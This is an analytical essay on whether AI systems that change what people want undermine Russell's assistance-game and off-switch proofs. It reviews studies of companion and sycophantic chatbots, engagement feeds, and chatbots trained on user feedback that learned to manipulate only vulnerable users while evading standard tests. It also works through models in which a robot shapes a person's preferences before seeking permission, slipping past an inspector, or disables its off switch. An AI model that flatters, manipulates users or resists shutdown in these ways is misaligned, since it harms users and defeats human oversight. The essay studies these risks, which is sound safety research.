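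The best evidence on lasting changes in what people want comes from chatbots that act like friends. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and relationship-seeking and others cool and formal. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation.

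At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who used the warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, a difference that grew over the month. At the end of the month, their wish for future AI companionship was also about 6 points stronger. People who talked to a warm version only once showed no such effect a month later.

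Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between wanting and liking. They classified 23 percent of participants as wanting the chatbot more over time while liking it less. The warm versions also did not detectably improve emotional or social health. A machine that gave that 23 percent more of what they asked for would have been serving a desire that it had helped create and that brought them less pleasure than before.

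Some of this could still be an update, since a person who had never confided in a chatbot might learn that it was pleasant and reasonably want to do it again. That explanation fits badly with the 23 percent whose liking fell as their wanting rose, but it could fit many of the others. The participants never said whether they welcomed the change in themselves.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied chatbots that tend to agree with users and affirm what they think. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Participants with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it twelve times over three weeks. Every group preferred advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with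 the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. People with the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with real-life social contact, rating it 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people.

These effects are modest, about 0.2 standard deviations each, but they concern whom people want to turn to, which is much closer to a preference than an opinion about a tax is. People's view of their friends shifted even though the chatbot only agreed with what people said and never argued for the change.

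### Whether changing people pays

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose how the system would behave. Kirk and colleagues made their chatbots warm, and Ibrahim and colleagues instructed theirs to flatter. The results show how such systems affect people, but the influence incentive is a claim about the behavior systems would learn in training without anyone asking for it.

Training chatbots to persuade can make them more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's opinions most, and used it to choose the chatbot's replies. This made open-source chatbots 2.3 points more persuasive on average. It raised one small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate.

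The most relevant evidence on optimizing for clicks is a February 2023 audit of Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then rated all the tweets. The algorithm's political tweets expressed much more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.75 standard deviations), and its tweets made users feel worse about the other party (by 0.17). Users said they valued the algorithm's tweets very slightly more overall, but valued its political tweets less than the chronological ones (by 0.18).

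Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with this algorithm. So the feed was gaining engagement with political tweets that users said they would rather not see. This failed to serve users' preferences, but it could have happened without changing them. The algorithm may have exploited an existing impulse to stare at angry posts. Milli and colleagues studied one point in time and say that the effects on how people felt may not last.

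They also tried ranking the same tweets by what people said they wanted. This made the feed less angry and less partisan, mostly by removing tweets from the other side and hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about as common. A feed that followed stated preferences could therefore show Harriet less from people she disagrees with.

Chatbot companies have run into a similar problem when training on users' approval. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and sometimes encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some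 expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

This is good evidence that training on approval can produce flattery in a commercial product, but not that the flattery changed what users wanted, which OpenAI doesn't report measuring. A flattering answer can earn a thumbs-up immediately. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had used a sycophantic chatbot were less willing to repair a conflict, yet they trusted the chatbot more and said they were more likely to return to it. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles of chatbot, and 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them. These reactions would give a company reason to supply flattery even if flattery had no effect on anyone's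 later tastes.

As a remedy, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first notice about the withdrawal, to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage empty praise that people soon tire of. But a model trained on satisfaction over months could also be rewarded for making people easier to satisfy, a risk Carroll and colleagues warned of when systems optimize over long horizons.

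*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows this kind of incentive at work, though only with simulated users. The researchers repeatedly trained chatbots to win approval from users played by other language models, and harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot learned to steer undecided users toward a harmful choice because users who made that choice rated it higher later in the conversation. The researchers had designed those users to enjoy the result, which the researchers admit is unrealistic.

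They also tried a therapy setting in which only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from what it knew about them, and behaved normally with everybody else. Standard tests often rated the manipulative chatbots no worse than the originals. Adding safety training reduced the harm only a little, and filtering out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation. This is a strong reason to test real products on vulnerable users separately, since an average over all users could hide the problem. The experiment can't show how often real users would reward a chatbot for harming them.

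### Whether feeds make people more predictable

Russell claims more specifically that feeds push people toward extremes because this makes their clicks easier to predict. None of the feed experiments described here reports whether users became more predictable, so the evidence on his claim is indirect.

Some of the evidence counts against the claim that optimized feeds push each user toward the nearest extreme. Turning on X's algorithm raised engagement without making people more partisan or more hostile to the other party. It did shift people toward conservative positions, but if the claim were right, liberals should have moved to the left. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. Changing how many hostile posts people saw had no measurable effect on how much time they spent on X or how often they reposted.

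The experiment by Stray and colleagues suggests that the incentive to divide people may differ between platforms. Their less divisive feeds cut active use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but raised active use of X by 0.32 minutes. If those differences reflect the effect of division on use, Facebook and Reddit would have a slight incentive to divide people, and X would have a slight incentive not to.

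Russell could fairly reply that the gains take longer to appear, so an experiment lasting a week or even six months could miss them. But then the experiments don't support his claim. They support a weaker one, that feeds can shift some political views and that at least one feed selected political posts its users didn't value.

Measuring predictability would take more than tracking a feed's accuracy, because accuracy improves as the feed collects more data on its users, even if they stay the same. In an invented example, a feed predicts 60 percent of a woman's choices in January and 75 percent in December. Researchers could train a new model on 100 of her January choices and another on 100 of her December choices, then test each on other choices from the same month and the same kind of menu. If the new models get 60 and 62 percent right, she has become only slightly more predictable, and most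 of the feed's improvement came from the extra data.

### What a decisive study would measure

A study could settle the matter by tracking people's considered preferences for a year or more while they used systems that differed only in their training objective. One group's feed might maximize the next click, another's might maximize clicks over the whole year, and a third's might show what users say they value on reflection. A control group could have a chronological feed.

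The researchers would first give everyone a set of choices, with enough time and information to think about them. They would repeat the same choices every few months and again after people had left the feed. The choices should cover more than politics. Kanwal and Tran give the example of a feed of short, exciting videos that gradually reduces people's appetite for longer material, which a survey about political parties would miss. Before recording a change, the researchers would correct any false beliefs the person had picked up and ask again. They would also ask people beforehand which changes they would accept, since Bob is always happy with his new opinions afterwards.

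Group averages wouldn't be enough, because changes in opposite directions could cancel out, as they did with Harriet's retreat. Kanwal and Tran suggest treating a person's preferences as a set of probabilities over possible choices and measuring the distance between two such sets. One measure they mention, the Wasserstein distance, accounts for how far the probabilities have moved as well as how much they have changed. People's answers also vary for no particular reason, so the researchers would have to compare these distances with those in the control group.

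To test whether changing users' preferences had increased clicks, the researchers could freeze the feed that maximized clicks over the year and show it to newcomers whose preferences matched those of its users at the start. If it did just as well with the newcomers, given the same amount of data about them, then its success didn't come from changing people's preferences. Another group could use a feed with the same long horizon but a path-specific objective, which gives no credit for clicks gained by changing preferences. If that group's preferences changed just as much, the change would probably be a side effect of showing people what they liked.

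Such a study would have to be large. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups takes about 16/d² people in each. Detecting an effect of 0.12, like the one Gauthier and colleagues found, would take about 1,100 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.03 would take nearly 18,000, or about 6,400 if people's answers at the start and end had a correlation of 0.8. A browser extension can reorder a feed for that many people, but only the platforms can retrain their own algorithms toward a different goal, and they would have to let outside researchers see the results. The researchers would also need to decide in advance when to stop, because if Russell is right, the group whose feed maximizes clicks over the year will be worse off for having taken part.

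## Whether the proofs survive, and what proponents concede

Experiments can't refute a theorem, but they can show that its assumptions fail in practice. The claim that machines could be provably beneficial depends mostly on two results about assistance games, which Russell summarizes in his later essay:

- Under certain assumptions about what the robot believes at the start, a robot that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to the human.
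- If a robot is unsure what the human wants, its incentive to let the human switch it off is never negative.

Both results assume that the robot can't change the preferences it is trying to satisfy. Without that assumption, much of the reasoning still works, but it can guarantee something Harriet would not want.

### Why a helper should do no harm on average

Russell credits the first result to the 2016 paper that introduced assistance games. The numbered theorems of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concern how to compute the best strategies and how people should teach robots, but the reasoning behind the result is easy to reconstruct. Let V(π^H, π^R) be Harriet's expected total reward when she follows policy π^H and Robbie follows policy π^R. One of Robbie's options is to do nothing. The best pair of policies must therefore be at least as good for Harriet as carrying on alone:

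max V(π^H, π^R) ≥ V(π^H_alone, π_noop).

Robbie's value to Harriet is the left side minus the right, so it can't be negative.

This guarantee holds on average over all the preferences Harriet might have, so a particular Harriet could still be unlucky. It also requires that Robbie's initial beliefs not be badly skewed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Harriet is asleep when Robbie has to answer a party invitation for her. Going is worth +10 to people who like parties and −10 to people who don't. If 30 percent of people like her enjoy parties, accepting is worth −4 on average. But if Robbie believes the figure is 90 percent, he expects +8 and accepts.

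The robot's initial beliefs must also treat the person's true preferences as possible. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) imagines that a paperclip is worth 12 cents to Harriet, but the robot Robbie is certain that it's worth between 25 and 75 cents. However long Robbie watches her, he ends up sure that the value is 25 cents (p. 201).

The proof assumes fixed preferences because it uses the same θ to score both sides of the inequality. If Robbie can change θ, someone has to decide which preferences to use for scoring. The inequality still holds if the score is real-time reward, but it no longer protects people. By that measure, a machine that shows Bob conspiracy videos for ten steps scores +700, even though the videos total −1,000 by the preferences he had before it started.

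The result holds up better if outcomes are scored by Harriet's present ranking of whole lives. She can then expect a life with Robbie to be at least as good, by her present judgment, as a life without him. The result does not guarantee the same by the preferences she has while living that life.

### Why an uncertain robot leaves the switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves the second result in a game with only a few moves. Robbie is considering an action worth U_a to Harriet, a number that only she knows. He can act at once, switch himself off, or tell her his plan and wait. If he waits, she either lets him go ahead or switches him off. The outcome is worth 0 to her if either of them switches him off.

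A rational Harriet lets him go ahead only when U_a is at least 0. Robbie's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of his next best option:

Δ = E[max(U_a, 0)] − max(E[U_a], 0).

This is never negative. It is strictly positive whenever Robbie thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

In Russell's example (pp. 197–199), Robbie is deciding whether to book a hotel for Harriet. He thinks it is worth somewhere between −40 and +60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking it immediately is worth 10 on average. If he asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that she will say yes, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Asking is worth 8 more because it lets her veto a bad hotel, which has a 40 percent chance of occurring and would be worth −20 on average.

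The proof relies on fixed preferences in two ways. First, chance picks U_a before Robbie moves, and none of his options changes it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which restates the original game, makes this explicit by adding a player called Nature that chooses the action's value. Second, the same number determines both Harriet's decision and Robbie's score. Her decision is useful to him only as evidence about his score. If lightning struck the switch instead, he would learn nothing from it and would have good reason to protect the switch from lightning.

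Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game has only one round and that Harriet's decision is Robbie's only source of information. If he had another source, he might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for himself. They leave games with several rounds to later work. Modeling Robbie's influence on Harriet would require such a game, because he would have to change her mind before asking her.

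### Influence before deference

Suppose, as an invented example, that Robbie's action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to Harriet. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, and so is switching himself off. Asking her first is worth 5, because half the time she lets him go ahead and the action is worth 10. Now suppose Robbie also has that extra move, and can first talk to her in a way that is certain to make her like the action.

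| What Robbie does | Average score by Harriet's later preferences | Average score by her initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0 | 0 |
| Switches himself off | 0 | 0 |
| Asks | 5 | 5 |
| Makes her like the action, then asks | 10 | 0 |

If Harriet's later preferences set Robbie's score, he does best by changing her mind and then asking for permission. He never touches the off switch, and she never presses it. An inspector who checked only whether the switch worked and whether Robbie respected it would find nothing wrong. But Harriet's answer no longer depends on what she originally wanted, so it gives no information about those original preferences.

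Robbie doesn't need to be very persuasive for this to be worthwhile. If he can win over a reluctant Harriet with probability q, and the attempt reduces his utility by c, then trying is worth 5 + 5q − c. That is better than simply asking whenever c is less than 5q, so if c is zero, any chance of success is enough.

Scoring Robbie by Harriet's initial preferences removes this incentive, as the last column shows. But it creates a different problem if he is sure what those preferences were. Suppose Harriet values the action at +10 on Monday, and Robbie knows it. By Tuesday she has changed her mind and reaches for the switch. By Monday's preferences, acting is still worth +10 and letting her stop him is worth 0, so he has reason to disable the switch.

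The off-switch paper addresses this in a corollary. If a robot is certain of the human's preferences, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational by the robot's own measure. The paper's example of someone who fails that test is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, who should not have a big red button. A robot that still followed Harriet's Monday preferences on Tuesday would treat her like the toddler, although she is an adult who has changed her mind.

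Robbie may still defer if he is unsure what Harriet wanted on Monday. Let p be the probability he assigns to her having originally liked the action, and suppose p is at least one-half. Let r be the chance that she has since switched to the opposite view. By her initial preferences, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and asking is worth 10(p − r). Asking is therefore better only when r is less than 1 − p, meaning that Harriet is less likely to have changed her view than Robbie is to have been wrong about her original one. The more certain he is of her original view, the smaller the chance of change at which he stops deferring. If he is 90 percent sure, he stops once that chance passes 10 percent.

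Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that if designers keep a robot more uncertain about human preferences than its evidence warrants, the robot is less valuable to people, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

Preference changes that Robbie doesn't cause are much less of a threat to the off-switch result, provided that his score reflects Harriet's current preferences. Suppose he is sure that she valued the action at +10 on Monday, thinks there is a 10 percent chance that she now values it at −10, and is scored by what it is worth to her now. Acting at once is worth 8 on average and asking is worth 9. If her preferences could never change, he would gain nothing by asking, so the possibility of change gives him a reason to keep checking with her. The off-switch result therefore survives changing preferences quite well, except when Robbie can cause the changes and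 benefit from them.

### Robots that learn too well

Robbie's way of learning also has to allow for changing preferences. Russell says that a robot will eventually stop deferring as it learns more (pp. 200–202). He thinks this is harmless if the robot has learned the human's true preferences, but harmful if it never considered them as a possibility. One of his examples is a Harriet who values paperclips at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 cents on weekends. A robot that looks for a single value has ruled her out in advance. Robbie likewise rules out any Harriet whose preferences change if he assumes that preferences are fixed.

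Suppose Harriet chooses tea or coffee once a day, and 90 percent of the time she picks the one she prefers. She chooses coffee for 20 days in a row and then comes to prefer tea. If Robbie began with even odds and assumes that her preference is fixed, each choice multiplies or divides his odds by nine, so she would have to choose tea 20 times in a row to bring him back to even odds. If he instead allows a 1 percent chance each day that her preference has changed, he will think she probably prefers tea after she chooses it twice in a row.

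That fix is easy in the tea example, but the program's newer results don't always include it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* studies a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. A standard robot assumes that the person works as if alone. When her move is the only sensible one for the first shape but one of two sensible moves for the second, the robot raises the probability it assigns to the first shape from b to at most 2b/(1 + b). A starting probability of 0.25 therefore rises to only 0.4. The robot goes on to build the wrong shape, and she cannot stop it.

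The proposed robot assumes instead that she picks her moves partly to inform it, and it works out the right shape after one move. This gives a person with a fixed goal more control. But the robot is then certain of that shape, and Bayesian updating can never raise the other shapes' probabilities from zero. If she changed her mind about the shape after the first move, a robot that believed goals were fixed would have no way to find out.

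### What the proponents have conceded

Russell acknowledged the problem from the start. In his 2019 book he called the plasticity of human preferences a serious challenge to the idea of provably beneficial AI, and wrote that designers need to better understand how preferences form (pp. 244–245). But he urged "extreme caution" only about deliberate preference engineering, not about machines that influence people in the ordinary course of helping them.

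His later essay, which cites work from 2020, lists plasticity among the open research problems. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), an essay in the journal *Daedalus*, goes further and calls plasticity "fundamentally important to the entire enterprise". Newborn babies lack the rich preferences of adults, so a theory that covers a whole human life can't treat change as an occasional disturbance. Russell asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two, but doesn't choose. He also says that a machine that gradually molds people's preferences resembles propaganda that makes people easier to govern.

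The same essay lists ways to generalize assistance games, including people who act irrationally, people who don't know their own preferences, and groups of people or robots. Changing preferences appear instead a few paragraphs later, among the unsolved problems.

In 2024, Carroll, Russell and their co-authors reported that each of the eight objectives they examined had a fault. That July, Russell (2024) said in the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* that researchers were making some progress on plasticity, which he still called "one of the major philosophical problems". He didn't say which work he meant. If it was the paper on the eight objectives, the progress was mostly in understanding why the obvious solutions fail. He also said that assistance games were still some distance from replacing products like ChatGPT.

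The 2026 papers concede the point through their assumptions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, which Russell co-wrote, allows preferences to vary but assumes the whole sequence is fixed before play, which it describes as a restriction. Abdel Sadek and colleagues find limits even with a single reward function. If a machine knows only that a learner's average regret goes to zero, it can in general infer only the learner's favorite action in each situation. That isn't enough for an off switch, because the machine needs to know whether the action it proposes is better than doing nothing. They get stronger guarantees by assuming that the person chooses better actions more often according to a precise formula, but they note that following the formula perfectly would require perfect estimates of each action's value.

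Russell's emphasis has changed more than his view. He once warned that preference plasticity might undermine the idea, and he now describes it as a hard problem on which work is advancing, but he has not presented it as solved. An August 2026 profile in Air Mail describes his proposal as a "relatively straightforward change in approach". That fairly describes making machines uncertain about their objectives, but it seems too optimistic about machines that can change what people want.

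### Whether the gap defeats the program

Russell lists more or less stable preferences among the assumptions without which "the game is up" (p. 189). Critics can reply that if machines can change people's preferences substantially, this assumption fails for the machines that worry him most. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues would go further and drop preference satisfaction as the main goal of a general-purpose machine. On their view, even a perfect proof that Robbie satisfies Harriet's preferences would concern the wrong goal.

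Critics could also object to the goal Russell sets in his 2024 talk. He asks for a mathematical problem such that, however well a machine solves it, people are "guaranteed to be happy with the result". A machine that turned Bob into a contented conspiracy theorist would meet this test if Bob's happiness were judged by asking him afterward. Russell clearly doesn't intend that, since he says in the same talk that machines should not satisfy preferences by manipulating them. But the test needs to include that condition, and most of the difficulty is in stating it precisely.

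Defenders see assistance games as a way to pose the problem, with the fixed θ as a first approximation. In the 2024 talk, Russell calls the game "a formulation of the AI problem". Researchers have already loosened other assumptions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows how to solve larger games with a human who isn't perfectly rational. However, the method is fast because it assumes that the human has full information, including about her own preferences.

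The defenders have a good point about what the framework could become, because an assistance game treats the person as a player who can notice what the machine is doing and respond. The DR-MDP lets her preferences respond to the machine but treats her as part of its surroundings. Suppose that in the earlier example Harriet has a chance d of noticing when Robbie tries to change her mind, and switches him off whenever she does. Influence is then worth 10(1 − d) to him, and asking is still worth 5. If she notices more than half the time, asking is worth more to him, even though he is scored by her later preferences.

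Researchers could use a model that combined the two approaches to study when people can protect themselves like this and when they need outside help. It would state the problem better than either model alone. But a better statement of the problem wouldn't make a machine safe, and d would probably fall as machines became more skillful. The gap isn't a reason to abandon the research program, but it does mean that the existing theorems don't show that a persuasive, long-lived assistant would be beneficial.

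### What "provably" can still mean

On page 187, Russell describes the kind of theorem he eventually wants. It would establish that, with very high probability, the machine's behavior will be almost as valuable to humans as the best that any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could achieve. The theorem would hold however intelligent the machine's components become.

Assuming fixed preferences fits badly with that last requirement, because more capable machines will often be better at changing people. Russell draws a comparison with structural engineering. Engineers can safely treat a beam as rigid while it bends only slightly, but under heavy compression a small bend creates sideways forces that bend it further. A machine's influence on preferences could grow in a similar way. If Robbie slightly changes what Harriet asks for, he learns from her new requests, and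 what he offers next may change her more.

Cybersecurity is a more encouraging comparison. Russell notes that password systems with sound mathematical proofs have failed because attackers listened to keyboards or measured voltages, which the proofs had left out. Security researchers responded by closing some of those channels, for example with code that produces the same voltage changes whatever the message. AI researchers could likewise state a limit on influence as an explicit assumption in a theorem, then test whether it holds.

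In the example with the extra move, suppose tests showed that Robbie's best attempt to persuade a reluctant Harriet would succeed at most 2 percent of the time. He could then gain at most 0.1 points by trying, so any penalty above 0.1 would make honest asking his best policy. This proof would rest on a measurable premise, but it would hold only for the machine and the people tested, and researchers would have to repeat the measurement for every more persuasive model. It would also require a way to detect the attempts and apply the penalty.

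Russell has also moved toward proofs of narrower properties. In the 2024 talk he says that "safe" is "too general a property to define", and proposes that developers prove their systems won't cross certain red lines. His examples include copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computers and advising terrorists on biological weapons. Computers could refuse to run software that lacks such a proof. Manipulating preferences isn't among his examples, and it would be hard to define clearly enough for the automatic detection he wants.

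He also suggests formal oracles, systems that only choose the next logically valid step in solving a problem. He thinks they would be reasonably easy to prove safe because they can't lie or manipulate. They might still influence people through which true results they reached first, but they have little opportunity to do so when someone asks for a proof of a particular theorem. A household assistant that chooses Harriet's news and talks to her every day has far more ways to change what she wants, and a proof that it is safe would have to cover all of them.
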